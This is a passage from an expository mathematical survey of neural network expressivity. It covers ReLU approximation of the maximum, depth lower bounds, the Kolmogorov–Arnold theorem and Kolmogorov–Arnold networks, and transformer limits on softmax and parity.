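The method fails near ties. With inputs 0.9, 0.899 and 0.2 and the same α, the second term is 0.899 − 0.1 = 0.799, so the network returns 1.699 instead of 0.9. Setting α = 1000 fixes this case, but no α fixes an exact tie. If all n inputs equal 1, the network returns n instead of 1, so its uniform error on the unit cube is at least n − 1 for every α. Its mean error still goes to zero as α grows, because fewer inputs are close enough to a tie to cause an error.

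This approximation works with integer weights, for which exact computation needs ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers. For a thousand inputs, exact computation takes ten hidden layers, but two are enough to achieve any positive mean error, however small. The lower bound of Haase and colleagues no longer applies once we allow such an error.

With more layers, the approximating network can be narrower. Safran and colleagues divide the inputs into small groups, approximate the maximum of each group with two hidden layers, and repeat the process on the results. The groups can get larger as fewer values remain. With groups of 2, then 4, then 16, then 256, eight hidden layers approximate the maximum of 32,768 inputs, with at most three neurons per input in any layer. The binary tree needs fifteen hidden layers for the same number of inputs. In general, about 2·log₂(log₂ n) hidden layers with at most 40n neurons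 each are enough for n inputs.

They also prove lower bounds that allow for error, with inputs distributed uniformly over the unit cube. If the first hidden layer has fewer than n neurons, the inputs can move in some direction without changing any of its weighted sums. This movement leaves the network's output constant but usually changes the maximum, so the mean squared error is at least of order n^(−4.5), whatever the activation and the depth.

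With two hidden layers, a width of order n² is necessary as well as sufficient, at least if the weights are no more than exponentially large in n. To prove this, Safran and colleagues draw a graph with one point for each input, and join two points unless some neuron in the first hidden layer depends on exactly those two inputs. If the layer has at most n²/5 neurons and n is large, more than n²/4 connections remain, so the graph must contain a triangle. No first-layer neuron depends on exactly two of the three inputs at its corners and nothing else. On part of the cube, the first hidden layer therefore doesn't help find the largest of the three, and the second hidden layer has to do it alone. One hidden layer of that width cannot do this accurately enough, so the mean squared error is at least some fixed negative power of n.

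Safran later adapted the argument to exact computation, where it needs no limit on the weights. With two hidden layers, the width must be at least about n²/8. With three, it must be at least 0.1·n^(4/3) once n is large enough, and the exponent keeps falling towards 1 as the depth increases. The proof relies on exactness. If a network equals the maximum near a point where all the inputs tie, Safran can remove its biases, at most doubling its width, so that it equals the maximum everywhere. The proof then sets unwanted inputs to huge negative values so that they can't be the maximum. A small mean error doesn't guarantee accuracy near any particular point, so the bias-removal step has no counterpart for approximation.

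With two hidden layers, approximation in the mean takes a width of order n². Exact computation takes at least that order and at most the enormous width given by Zimmermann's formula, but nobody knows where in that range the required width lies.

### A depth bound that depends on infinite precision

*Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) gives an even clearer example of a lower bound that applies only to exact computation. Each of the n input bits determines whether one of the first n prime numbers is included in a product, and the target function is the square root of that product. With three bits, the input 1, 0, 1 selects 2 and 5, so the output is √10.

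A deep network can multiply in one factor at a time. Let a be the result so far, x the next bit and θ the square root of the next prime. Then

ReLU(a − Mx) + ReLU(θa − M(1 − x))

equals a if x = 0 and θa if x = 1, provided that M is large enough to switch off the unwanted neuron. This takes n hidden layers of two neurons each, if every layer can read its own input bit.

Shallow networks have to be very large. For a given input, some neurons are on and the rest output zero. The network's output is a sum over the paths that pass only through neurons that are on. Each path contributes the product of its weights times its starting value, which is either an input bit or the constant 1. Every output is therefore a sum of numbers from one fixed list, which contains the product of the weights along each path.

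The 2ⁿ possible outputs are 1, √2, √3, √5, √6 and so on. Besicovitch proved in 1940 that none of them is a sum of rational multiples of the others. Sums of entries from a list of m numbers can include at most m values that are independent in this sense, so the network needs at least 2ⁿ paths. A network with H hidden layers of width w, where w is at least n, has at most on the order of w^(H+1) paths. For a thousand bits and nine hidden layers, the width must be at least about 2¹⁰⁰.

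Rounding the outputs to any number of binary digits turns them all into fractions. Every fraction is a fractional multiple of 1, so the argument no longer excludes anything. Krishnan and Mossel point out that a shallow circuit can compute the rounded outputs. It adds the logarithms of the selected factors and takes the exponential of the total. The number of layers stays fixed, and the size grows only polynomially with n and the number of digits. Each gate tests whether a weighted sum of bits reaches a threshold, which two ReLU neurons can also do.

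The reliance on infinite precision makes a proof possible. Krishnan and Mossel show that proving a similar depth bound for networks with yes-or-no outputs and limited-precision weights would solve a long-standing open problem about threshold circuits.

### Depth separations that allow for error

Any lower bound for approximation also applies to exact computation. A lower bound for exact computation applies to approximation only if its proof also shows that every smaller network has an error of at least some fixed positive size.

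Telgarsky proved a bound of this stronger kind in 2016, using the sawtooth that Yarotsky later used to approximate x². A network with s hidden layers of two neurons each can compute the sawtooth with 2^(s−1) teeth. If the graph of another network has p straight pieces, they meet at p − 1 points, each inside at most one tooth. When p is at most 2^(s−1), there are fewer meeting points than teeth, so the graph is a straight line across at least one whole tooth. The tooth goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, so the line differs from it by at least ½ somewhere.

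The smaller network is also a poor approximation in mean error (the L^1 distance). Across a whole tooth, every straight line has an average error of at least ¼. If the network has at most half as many linear pieces as there are teeth, it is straight across more than half of the teeth, so its mean error is more than ⅛.

For s = 41, the deep network has 82 neurons. A network with two hidden layers of n neurons each has at most (2n)² pieces, so n must exceed 500,000 to bring the uniform error below ½. A network with one hidden layer would need about a trillion neurons. Telgarsky's theorem gives such functions for every depth. As Krishnan and Mossel summarize it, for every k, a network of constant width with on the order of k³ layers can compute some function of one variable that networks with on the order of k layers cannot even approximate unless they have on the order of 2ᵏ neurons.

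Also in 2016, Eldan and Shamir proved a gap between networks with one hidden layer and networks with two, without counting pieces. They found a function of d inputs that a network with two hidden layers can approximate with width polynomial in d. By the universal approximation theorem, a network with one hidden layer can approximate the same function, but needs width exponential in d to get the mean squared error below a fixed constant.

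Eldan and Shamir's proof compares the frequencies in the network with those in the target. A neuron in the first hidden layer depends on its inputs only through w·x, so it varies in a single direction and its frequencies lie on one line through the origin. Weighting the inputs by how often they occur thickens that line into a tube. The target has high frequencies in all directions, and covering them takes exponentially many tubes. Safran and colleagues used the same method to show that a network with one hidden layer needs more and more neurons to approximate the maximum as n grows. Their result is weaker because the required width is not exponential in n, but it applies to a function people use, with uniformly distributed inputs, whereas Eldan and Shamir constructed their target and input distribution specially.

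Even when a bound allows for error, we have to compare the error with the size of the target. The sawtooth with s = 41 has slopes of about two trillion. Dividing it by 2⁴¹ gives slopes of 1 and −1, the same steepness as the maximum, but leaves teeth less than 10⁻¹² high. The zero function approximates this sawtooth to within that height, so depth brings no advantage at any larger tolerance. Changing the domain can have the opposite effect. Widening the input range of the maximum from [0, 1] to [0, n] multiplies the squared errors in Safran and colleagues' lower bounds by n². Over a wide enough range, a network that is too narrow cannot achieve even a constant error. A depth bound therefore applies to a practical problem only if the problem's tolerance is smaller than the theorem's error when both use the same distance, weights and scale.

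## The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem: exact representation of every continuous function

Two hidden layers of ReLU neurons can compute every CPWL function exactly. If we can choose some of the activation functions to suit the target, two hidden layers can compute every continuous function on a cube exactly, including x² and sin x. This second result follows from a theorem that Kolmogorov and Arnold proved in 1956–57.

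Dzhenzher (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold stability for discontinuous functions*, states it for any number n ≥ 2 of inputs. With two inputs, it says that there are five continuous functions φ₁, …, φ₅ on [0, 1] such that, for every continuous function f on the unit square, there is a continuous function g with

f(x, y) = g(φ₁(x) + √2·φ₁(y)) + g(φ₂(x) + √2·φ₂(y)) + … + g(φ₅(x) + √2·φ₅(y))

at every point of the square. With n inputs there are 2n + 1 terms, each applying g to a weighted sum of n one-variable functions. The inner functions φ come before f in the statement, so the same ones work for every target. Only the outer function g depends on f. Kolmogorov's own version had a different outer function in each term, and Lorentz showed in 1962 that one is enough.

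The theorem settled a version of Hilbert's thirteenth problem, posed in 1900. Hilbert expected that some continuous functions of three variables could not be built from continuous functions of two. Arnold proved that all of them can be, and Kolmogorov showed that continuous functions of one variable and addition are enough.

### Multiplication from sums and one-variable functions

For positive numbers, xy = e^(ln x + ln y), an example that Poggio and Girosi (1989) give in *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*. The inner function is the logarithm and the outer one is the exponential. This fails at x = 0, where the logarithm is undefined, but two terms cover the whole square:

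xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²

The maximum uses the same two inner sums, x + y and x − y, with different outer functions:

max(x, y) = ½(x + y) + ½|x − y|

These two sums do not work for every target, though. Take any function of the form f(x, y) = g₁(x + y) + g₂(x − y) and calculate

f(½, 0) − f(1, ½) + f(½, 1) − f(0, ½).

The sums x + y at the four points are ½, 1½, 1½ and ½, so the g₁ terms cancel. The differences x − y are ½, ½, −½ and −½, so the g₂ terms cancel too, and the result is always 0. For x²y it is 0 − ½ + ¼ − 0 = −¼, so no choice of g₁ and g₂ gives x²y exactly, and every choice has an error of at least 1/16 at one of the four points. The theorem's inner functions have to avoid all such cancellations.

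### The idea of the proof

Without continuity the theorem is easy, as Schmidt-Hieber (2020) shows in *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited*. Let ψ spread out the decimal digits of a number by putting a zero after each one, so that ψ(0.37) = 0.307 and ψ(0.82) = 0.802. Then

ψ(0.37) + ψ(0.82)/10 = 0.307 + 0.0802 = 0.3872.

The digits of x and y alternate in the sum, so the sum determines both numbers. If g recovers x and y from the sum and returns f(x, y), one term is enough for any function f. But ψ is discontinuous. Its values approach 0.40909… just below 0.5, then jump to 0.5 at 0.5. No continuous real-valued function can take a different value at every point of the square, so a continuous version needs more terms.

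*Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant* (Kůrková, 1991) outlines how the extra terms help. Suppose φ is a staircase, flat on many short intervals and rising steeply in the narrow gaps between them. Then φ(x) + √2·φ(y) is constant on each of many small boxes that nearly fill the square. If the heights of the steps are different fractions, every box has its own value, because a + b√2 determines the fractions a and b. Without the √2, a box with heights 0.3 and 0.5 would have the same value as one with heights 0.5 and 0.3. We can therefore choose the value of g separately for each box.

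The gaps remain a problem, so the proof uses five staircases, with their gaps shifted so that no number lies in a gap of more than one. For any point (x, y), x lies in a gap of at most one staircase and y in a gap of at most one, so the point lies inside a box in at least three of the five grids.

Let M be the largest value of |f|. On each box, set g to one third of the value of f at some point of the box, and keep g between −M/3 and M/3 elsewhere. At a point that lies in three boxes, the three corresponding terms add up to about f, and the other two contribute at most 2M/3 in absolute value. The same bound holds for points in four or five boxes. If the boxes are small enough, the error is at most 0.7M everywhere.

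The error is a continuous function, so we can treat it as a new target and repeat the process with finer staircases. The error then falls to 0.49M, and after 20 rounds it is below 0.001M. The corrections to g shrink at the same rate, so they add up to a continuous function that makes the formula exact.

The same inner functions must work in every round and for every target. Kolmogorov's construction therefore replaces each step of the staircase with smaller steps, and repeats this without end. The limit is a strictly increasing function with a fractal graph. Kahane later used Baire's theorem to prove that most choices of increasing inner functions work.

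### Why most functions are no longer out of reach

By the Baire argument, networks with a fixed continuous activation cannot exactly represent most continuous functions, because finitely many bounded weights produce only a compact set of functions. The Kolmogorov–Arnold formula replaces those weights with the function g, which can be any continuous function on an interval. No finite list of adjustable numbers continuously describes all of these functions, and they do not form a compact set even if we bound the size of g.

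If we required a ReLU network to compute g, the Baire argument would apply again. Each round of the proof would add neurons, and no finite network could include all the rounds. The exact formula has only five terms because g is itself the sum of infinitely many corrections.

If the activation g can be chosen after the target function, exact representation is trivial for a target with one input, because g can be the target itself. The result is nontrivial for targets with several inputs, since g still takes only one.

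### Ismailov's corrections

Many papers quote the theorem for functions it does not cover. As an example, Ismailov cites the 2024 paper in which Liu and colleagues introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks. They wrote that addition is the only true function of several variables, since every other one can be built from sums and one-variable functions. Kolmogorov's theorem gives this only for continuous functions, so it does not cover division, for example. Other papers state the theorem for continuous functions on any bounded region. The original covers compact sets, because a continuous function on a compact set extends continuously to a cube around it. The function 1/(xy) is continuous on the unit square without its edges, which is bounded but not compact, and it has no such extension.

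The broader claims are nevertheless true. In 2023 Ismailov proved that the formula represents every function on the cube, continuous or not, though a discontinuous target needs a discontinuous outer function.

We can see why by treating the values of g as unknowns. Each point (x, y) then gives one linear equation in which five values of g must add up to f(x, y). For the inner sums x + y and x − y, the equations at the four points above were dependent, so x²y could not be represented. If the equations for Kolmogorov's inner functions were dependent at some finite set of points, some continuous function could not be represented either, which would contradict the theorem. The equations are therefore independent and have a solution for any right-hand side. For unbounded targets, Dzhenzher's proof uses Zorn's lemma to show that g exists, but it doesn't give a way to construct g.

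### Irrelevant or relevant?

Hecht-Nielsen suggested in 1987 that Kolmogorov's theorem could help explain networks with several layers. In 1989 Girosi and Poggio replied with a note subtitled *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Irrelevant*. Their longer memo (Poggio and Girosi, 1989) sets out two objections.

Their first objection is that the inner functions are too rough. A network has to be smooth to generalize from examples and tolerate noise, and rough functions are hard to store with limited precision. Smoother inner functions do not always exist. Vitushkin had proved in 1954 that some continuously differentiable functions of two variables cannot be built from sums and continuously differentiable functions of one variable. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), the inner functions can satisfy a Lipschitz bound, but making them differentiable destroys the exact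 representation.

The second objection is that g changes with each target function, whereas a learning algorithm needs a fixed formula with adjustable numbers. Poggio and Girosi added that storing g takes at least as many bits as storing f. They concluded that finding a usable exact representation was hopeless, but pointed to then-recent proofs that networks with one or two hidden layers of sigmoidal neurons can approximate every continuous function.

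Kůrková accepted both objections to the exact theorem and settled for approximation. The fractal functions are limits of staircases, and finite sums of sigmoidal neurons can approximate a staircase. If the construction stops after finitely many steps, the result is an ordinary network with two hidden layers and finitely many weights in place of g. One hidden layer is enough for approximation, but Kůrková argued that Kolmogorov's more direct method shows how to build the network and how many neurons it needs.

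For n inputs, the estimate is nm(m + 1) neurons in the first hidden layer and m²(m + 1)ⁿ in the second, where m grows as the tolerance shrinks. With two inputs and m = 10, the layers have 220 and 12,100 neurons. With ten inputs and m = 21, the second layer has more than 10¹⁶. Schmidt-Hieber points out that standard approximation methods need fewer parameters for the same accuracy.

So Girosi and Poggio were right about exact representation, and Kůrková was right that the proof also yields approximations. Schmidt-Hieber later made these approximations efficient for targets with limited slope. His method interleaves the first K binary digits of each input and encodes the result so that different digit strings stay well apart. A deep ReLU network extracts the digits, and its last hidden layer turns them into an approximate value of f.

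With two inputs and K = 10, the network has 23 hidden layers. The first 22 have at most eight neurons each, and the last has 1,048,577. If the target stays between −1 and 1 and never changes by more than the larger change in its two inputs, the mean error is at most about 0.004. Only the weights around the last hidden layer depend on the target. The rest of the network approximates the inner function, so Schmidt-Hieber regards the theorem as a model of a deep network rather than one with two hidden layers.

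### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), each connection has an adjustable one-variable function instead of a weight, and the neurons only add. If these could be any continuous functions, Kolmogorov's formula would be a KAN with 2n + 1 neurons between the inputs and the output.

In practice the adjustable functions are splines, which are polynomials joined smoothly at the points of a grid, often with a multiple of one fixed function added. Each spline on a given grid has finitely many coefficients, so the Baire argument for ordinary networks also applies to KANs. Most continuous functions are therefore outside the class, however wide and deep the KANs are.

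Liu and colleagues proved an approximation theorem, which Mukherjee and Talukdar reproduce. Suppose the target equals a KAN whose one-variable functions all have four continuous derivatives. Then replacing these functions with cubic splines on a grid of G intervals gives an error of at most C/G⁴ for some constant C, so doubling G divides the bound by 16. C may depend on the number of inputs, but the exponent does not, because each spline approximates a function of one variable.

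The theorem covers only targets with such a smooth representation. Liu and colleagues give the example

f(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²)).

The first layer squares the inputs and adds them in pairs, the second takes the sine of each sum and adds the results, and the third applies the exponential. All the functions in these layers are smooth, which may be impossible with only the two layers of Kolmogorov's formula.

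Depth helps with this target but not with all of them. Vitushkin compared classes of functions by dividing the number of derivatives by the number of inputs, and proved that functions with a higher ratio cannot represent every function with a lower one. One-variable functions with four derivatives have a ratio of 4, while two-variable functions with seven derivatives have a ratio of 3½, so some of these two-variable functions have no KAN representation, at any depth, that is as smooth as the theorem requires. *Singularity Formation* (2026) argues that the outlook is better in practice because most functions in science are smooth and combine only a few variables at a time.

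*Necessary and sufficient conditions for universality of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks* (Ismailov, 2026) stresses that the earlier result of Liu and colleagues is not a universal approximation theorem, since it assumes a representation of the target. The paper proves such a theorem for KANs, showing that deep spline KANs can approximate every continuous function on a compact set, even with the grid and the degree of the splines fixed in advance. More generally, it is enough for each connection to have either an affine function or one fixed continuous, non-affine function σ. If σ is not a polynomial, such KANs include all ordinary networks with one hidden layer and activation σ. If σ is a polynomial, they can multiply exactly and so compute every polynomial.

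These results do not show that KANs are better than ordinary networks. Mukherjee and Talukdar write that nobody has yet thoroughly compared their approximation rates and the number of parameters they need.

Dzhenzher describes another result as a guarantee of robustness for KANs. If a known, continuous and invertible distortion from some countable list changes the inner functions, a new outer function g can restore the exact representation. But g must be chosen after the distortion, from all possible functions, so the result doesn't protect a trained KAN with fixed splines.

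### A fixed number of neurons for every target

With a specially built activation, one neuron can approximate every continuous function of one variable. Kolmogorov's formula reduces functions of several variables to functions of one, so a network of fixed size built from such neurons can approximate every continuous function of n variables to any accuracy.

Maiorov and Pinkus first did this in 1999. Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021) explain the construction in *Deep Network Approximation*. As in the one-neuron construction, the activation contains a copy of every polynomial with rational coefficients, but here the copies are tilted so that the whole curve keeps rising. Three neurons can pick out a polynomial and remove the tilt. Kolmogorov's formula has 2n + 1 outer functions, which take 3(2n + 1) = 6n + 3 neurons. Each outer function needs a sum of n inner functions, which takes 3n more.

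The usual total for this network is 9n + 3 neurons, but that assumes all the outer neurons share the same 3n inner ones. In the formula Schmidt-Hieber gives, the inner weights differ from one outer neuron to the next, so an ordinary network may need 3n inner neurons for each. The same applies to a smaller network by Ismailov, whose activation needs only one neuron per one-variable function. Ismailov counts 3n + 1 neurons, but the inner biases differ, which makes the total (n + 1)(2n + 1). The table uses the larger counts.

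| Construction | Hidden layers | Neurons for n inputs | n = 2 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maiorov and Pinkus | 2 | (3n + 1)(6n + 3) | 105 | 1,953 |
| Ismailov | 2 | (n + 1)(2n + 1) | 15 | 231 |
| Shen and colleagues | 11 | 396n(2n + 1) | 3,960 | 83,160 |

Shen and colleagues need more neurons than Maiorov and Pinkus because they use a simpler activation. It is x/(1 + |x|) for negative x and, for all other x, a triangular wave that equals 0 at even integers and 1 at odd ones. Nobody has a practical way to calculate Maiorov and Pinkus's activation.

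To approximate a function of one variable, Shen and colleagues divide its domain into K short intervals. One part of the network turns any input in the k-th interval into the number k. A second part turns k into approximately the desired value yₖ by applying the wave to w/(π + k), where w is a single adjustable weight. They prove that for any K desired values between 0 and 1 and any tolerance, some w brings every output within that tolerance of its desired value. For example, if the desired values are 0 and 1, w = 149.1 gives 0.0006 at k = 1 and 0.9988 at k = 2.

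### Where the information is

Matching more values requires a much larger w. For a randomly chosen large w, the wave comes within 0.01 of a given value about 2% of the time, and its outputs for different k behave as if they were independent. To match 100 values, we would therefore have to search about 1/0.02¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁷⁰, possibilities. The information about the target is in the roughly 170 digits of w, while an ordinary 64-bit floating-point number holds about 16 digits.

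The biases in Maiorov and Pinkus's network determine which of the stored polynomials to use, while the shape of g in Kolmogorov's exact formula encodes the function being represented.

The weights must store this information whatever the activation function. We can divide the ten-dimensional unit cube into 50¹⁰ small cubes of side 0.02 and put a bump of height 0.01 or −0.01 in the middle of each, with slopes no greater than 1. Any two of the resulting functions differ by 0.02 at the centre of some small cube, so no single network can approximate both with an error below 0.01. There are 2 to the power 50¹⁰ such functions, so the weights must hold at least 50¹⁰ bits, or about 10¹⁷. Shen and colleagues adjust 5,437(n + 1)(2n + 1) weights, about 1.26 million for ten inputs, so some targets would require an average of at least about 78 billion bits per weight.

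Shen and colleagues call this the "curse of memory". They suggest that the functions people want in practice may need far less precision, and show that adding neurons can make the weights much smaller. They also note that their activation is easy to compute, but that they have no guarantee of finding the right weights from data.

In one experiment, they trained networks with four hidden layers of 80 neurons on a million samples of a rapidly oscillating function of two variables. The largest test error averaged 0.015 with their activation and 0.037 with ReLU. The result is evidence that the activation can be useful in ordinary training, but because the networks were much smaller than the theorem requires, it doesn't show that training can find the weights whose existence the theorem proves.

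Even with unlimited precision, these networks cannot represent every continuous function exactly, because the activation is fixed and continuous. But they can represent some classification functions exactly. Shen and colleagues prove that 12 hidden layers of the same width are enough if the inputs lie in finitely many disjoint compact sets and the target has a constant rational value on each. The network's output can change in the gaps between the sets, where the target is undefined.

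## Transformers: softmax, exact zeros and inputs of any length

A transformer reads a sequence of symbols from a finite vocabulary, so it has only finitely many possible inputs of any one length. A large enough network can fit almost any function on finitely many inputs exactly. Exact representation can still fail because softmax, the function that produces a transformer's probabilities, never returns exactly 0 or 1, and because a transformer with fixed weights may have to handle inputs of every length.

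That function is softmax. It turns a list of scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight of item i = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

A language model applies softmax at the end to turn its score for each word in the vocabulary into the probability that the word comes next. It also applies softmax inside every layer in a step called attention. At each position, an attention head computes a score for every position in the sequence (or only for the earlier ones), uses softmax to turn the scores into weights, and returns the weighted average of lists of numbers held at those positions. A small ReLU network then processes the result at each position separately. The model receives the order of the symbols through position vectors, which are lists of numbers that depend on each symbol's place in the sequence.

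### Words with probability zero

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) considers a source that writes zeros and ones with equal probability and can stop only after an even number of ones. After an odd number, the symbol that ends the sequence has probability exactly 0. Softmax gives every symbol a positive probability, since e^s is positive for every real s, so no language model with a softmax output can represent this source exactly, whatever its size.

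A transformer can bring a softmax probability close to zero on any given input by widening the gap between the scores. If there are two options and the correct one's score is higher by g, the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct option, is ln(1 + e^(−g)). This is about 0.000045 for g = 10 and 0.000000002 for g = 20. The loss never reaches zero, so no scores minimize it, and scores that bring it ever closer to zero must diverge, like the growing weights of networks of fixed size. Softmax can produce exactly the distributions without zeros, and the closure of this set contains all distributions.

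The missing zero does no harm if the user always takes the most probable word, because any positive gap then gives the correct word. But the small probabilities add up when the user draws words at random. With a gap of 10 at each of 10,000 steps, the chance of drawing an impossible word at least once is about 36%. A computer's softmax can still return exact zeros, because in 32-bit arithmetic e^(−g) rounds to 0 once the gap g reaches about 104.

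### Attention that picks one item

Some tasks depend on a single item, such as the first symbol or the largest number. "Hard" attention gives all its weight to the item with the highest score. Softmax attention can't do this when there are two or more items, but it gets arbitrarily close as we multiply all the scores by a growing factor λ. In the limit, items that tie for the highest score share all the weight equally. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) defines both kinds of attention this way, with a "temperature" that corresponds to 1/λ.

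If the highest of n scores exceeds each of the others by 1, the top item gets a weight of 1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−λ)).

| Number of items | Top weight with λ = 10 | Top weight with λ = 2 ln n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 99.9999% |

For every length n, some λ brings softmax as close to hard attention as we like, but no single λ does this for all lengths, so the order of the quantifiers matters as it did for tolerances. Letting λ grow with the logarithm of n removes the problem. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) proposed multiplying the scores by log n, and *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) notes that the Qwen language models have used this scaling.

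Without it, attention has to spread out. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that if the highest and lowest scores never differ by more than δ, no item among n can get a weight above e^δ/n. They also show that in a transformer with fixed weights and finitely many possible input vectors, one δ is enough for all lengths, because every layer is continuous and an average of bounded values stays within the same bounds. (Position vectors that grow with the position fall outside this result.)

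They measured the spread δ in Google's Gemma models on about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of code. In the model with two billion parameters, δ averaged 5.69 across the attention heads. A head with that spread can give at most about 7% of its weight to any one of 4,000 tokens. The largest spread in that model was 14.78, which allows up to 99.8% of the weight on one token, so the bound becomes restrictive at very different input lengths for different heads.

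Veličković and colleagues trained a network with one attention head on sets of 5 to 16 items. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten labels, and the network had to return the label of the item with the highest priority. Its accuracy was 98.6% for sets of 16, 81.3% for 256, 53.8% for 1,024 and 12.4% for 16,384. Random guessing would give 10%. Lowering the temperature when the weights were too spread out, without retraining, raised accuracy only to 57.7% for sets of 1,024 and 14.0% for sets of 16,384.

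The decline probably has another cause besides spreading. The two highest of n random priorities differ by 1/(n + 1) on average, which is 0.06 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384. The top two items are therefore harder to tell apart in larger sets, and the highest score may go to the wrong one.

Spread-out attention can still give exact answers. Take the question of whether a string of n bits contains a 1. Put a start symbol in front and give all n + 1 positions equal weight. If k bits are ones, the head returns k/(n + 1), and it can also return 1/(n + 1), the weight of the start symbol. The difference

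k/(n + 1) − ½·1/(n + 1)

is positive if there is a 1 and negative if there is none, at every length. But for a million bits, the two closest cases give +0.0000005 and −0.0000005. The sign is exact, while the size of the output fades away.

The network needs the start symbol or some other source of information about n. Without either, a string of zeros gives the same output at every length, and a single 1 among enough zeros changes that output too little to change the answer. Veličković and colleagues prove that this causes a network like theirs, which has no start symbol, to make errors on large enough sets.

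### Hahn's two results on parity

Researchers have studied this conflict most closely for parity, which is whether the number of ones in a string is odd. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so a network can't ignore any bit.

A transformer can easily compute parity at one fixed length n. Equal attention gives k/n, where k is the number of 1s, and a ReLU network with about n neurons can compute a zigzag that is high at odd k and low at even k. Hahn points out that for any limit on the length, some transformer is correct on all shorter inputs. The open question was whether one transformer with fixed weights could handle every length.

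Hahn's first result is that no transformer using hard attention, with ties going to the earliest position, can give the correct yes-or-no parity label to every string, whatever its weights, activation functions or precision. The proof fixes a small share of the input bits so that every head in the first layer attends to them and ignores nearly all the others. Repeating this for each layer leaves an output that depends on a bounded number of the free bits, however long the input. In a long enough string, some free bit therefore has no influence on the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the output, so the transformer mislabels one of the two strings.

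A hard attention head that always picks a single item cannot take an average, so it cannot count. In the limit, softmax attention puts all its weight on the highest-scoring items, but it can still average and count because tied items share that weight.

For softmax attention, Hahn proves that if the weights and position vectors are bounded and the activations have a Lipschitz bound, changing one symbol before the last position changes the final output by at most a constant divided by the input length n. Suppose the earlier source, which can stop only after an even number of ones, does so with probability 0.1. Two long strings that differ in one bit then need stopping probabilities of 0.1 and 0, but the transformer gives them almost the same probability, so it is off by almost 0.05 on at least one of them.

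This is a limit on approximation across all lengths. Hahn does not show that the softmax transformer's labels are wrong, and explains that equally strong limits for softmax attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. The constant in the proof's bound on a single attention weight can also be very large. If scores range from −10 to 10, the bound is e²⁰/(n − 1), which stays above 1, the largest possible weight, until the input has about 485 million symbols.

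### An exact answer with almost no confidence

Chiang and Cholak then built a two-layer transformer that recognizes parity at every length, meaning that its output probability is above ½ for every string it should accept and for no others.

Their construction numbers the positions from 0, where the start symbol stands, to n − 1. In the first layer, equal attention gives every position the values k/n and 1/n, and the position vector supplies i/n. Three ReLU neurons then compute

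(ReLU(k − i − 1) − 2·ReLU(k − i) + ReLU(k − i + 1))/n.

This is a tent, equal to 1/n at position i = k and 0 at all other positions. The second layer only has to determine whether the marked position is odd or even. One head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more to even ones, and the network subtracts the second result from the first. In the string 10110, for example, k = 3. The first head gives position 3 more weight than the second does, so the result is positive.

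For even n, the result is 2·tanh(c)/n², with a plus sign if k is odd and a minus sign if k is even, where c is a positive constant that sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. A 9-bit string with odd parity gets a probability below 0.505, and a 999-bit string gets one below 0.5000005. Chiang and Cholak implemented the network and found perfect accuracy on strings of up to 1,000 bits, but its average loss approached 1 bit per string, the same as assigning each answer a probability of 1/2.

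Exact representation is usually harder than approximation. Here, however, the labels can be exactly right while the probabilities stay almost ½ away from their targets of 0 and 1, because the label comes from a threshold applied to the network's output. A threshold can turn an arbitrarily small difference into a definite answer. Labels sampled from the output probabilities would be almost random.

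Layer normalization can act as such a threshold inside the network. It subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Applied to s, −s and some zeros, it returns a list that depends on the sign of s but not on its size. Chiang and Cholak use this to bring the loss below any positive tolerance for inputs of every length. In practice, programmers add a small constant such as 0.00001 to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. That makes the operation continuous, and the loss of the parity network again climbs towards 1 bit as inputs get longer.

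### Parity without length-dependent positions

The position vectors in this construction contain i/n, so they change whenever the length does. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) gives a three-layer construction without this dependence. In its definition, a transformer recognizes parity if its first output number is positive for strings with an even number of ones and negative for strings with an odd number.

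The first two layers compute a score aᵢ for each position i, and position k alone has the highest score. A separate step handles strings with no ones. The third layer multiplies the scores by a large number f(n) and averages the values (−1)ⁱ. As f(n) grows, attention concentrates on position k and the average approaches (−1)ᵏ. There are finitely many strings of length n, so some f(n) brings the average within ⅓ of (−1)ᵏ for all of them.

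The transformer computes f(n) from position vectors that do not depend on n. For f(n) = n², the positions hold the numbers 1, 7, 19, 37 and so on, the differences between successive cubes, whose running averages are 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The same method works for any f, but the numbers at the positions may have to grow very fast, and Kozachinskiy and Steifer give no bound on that growth.

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) constructs a transformer that computes parity, meaning that its single most probable token is correct for every string of every length, with ties counted as failures. The transformer has four layers, softmax attention and no layer normalization, and its position vectors grow no faster than a fixed power of the position i. It also works when each position has access only to earlier ones, as in most language models. On long inputs,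 the outputs for even and odd strings still differ by at least a fixed amount. Hahn's bound does not apply because the position vectors, and therefore the attention scores, are unbounded.

The construction needs precise arithmetic. When k is proportional to n, the score at position k exceeds the others by an amount of order n⁶, but the transformer computes that score from terms of order n⁹. Ignoring constant factors, the numbers need about 3·log₂ n significant bits. That is about 30 bits for n = 1,000, while 32-bit floating-point numbers have 24.

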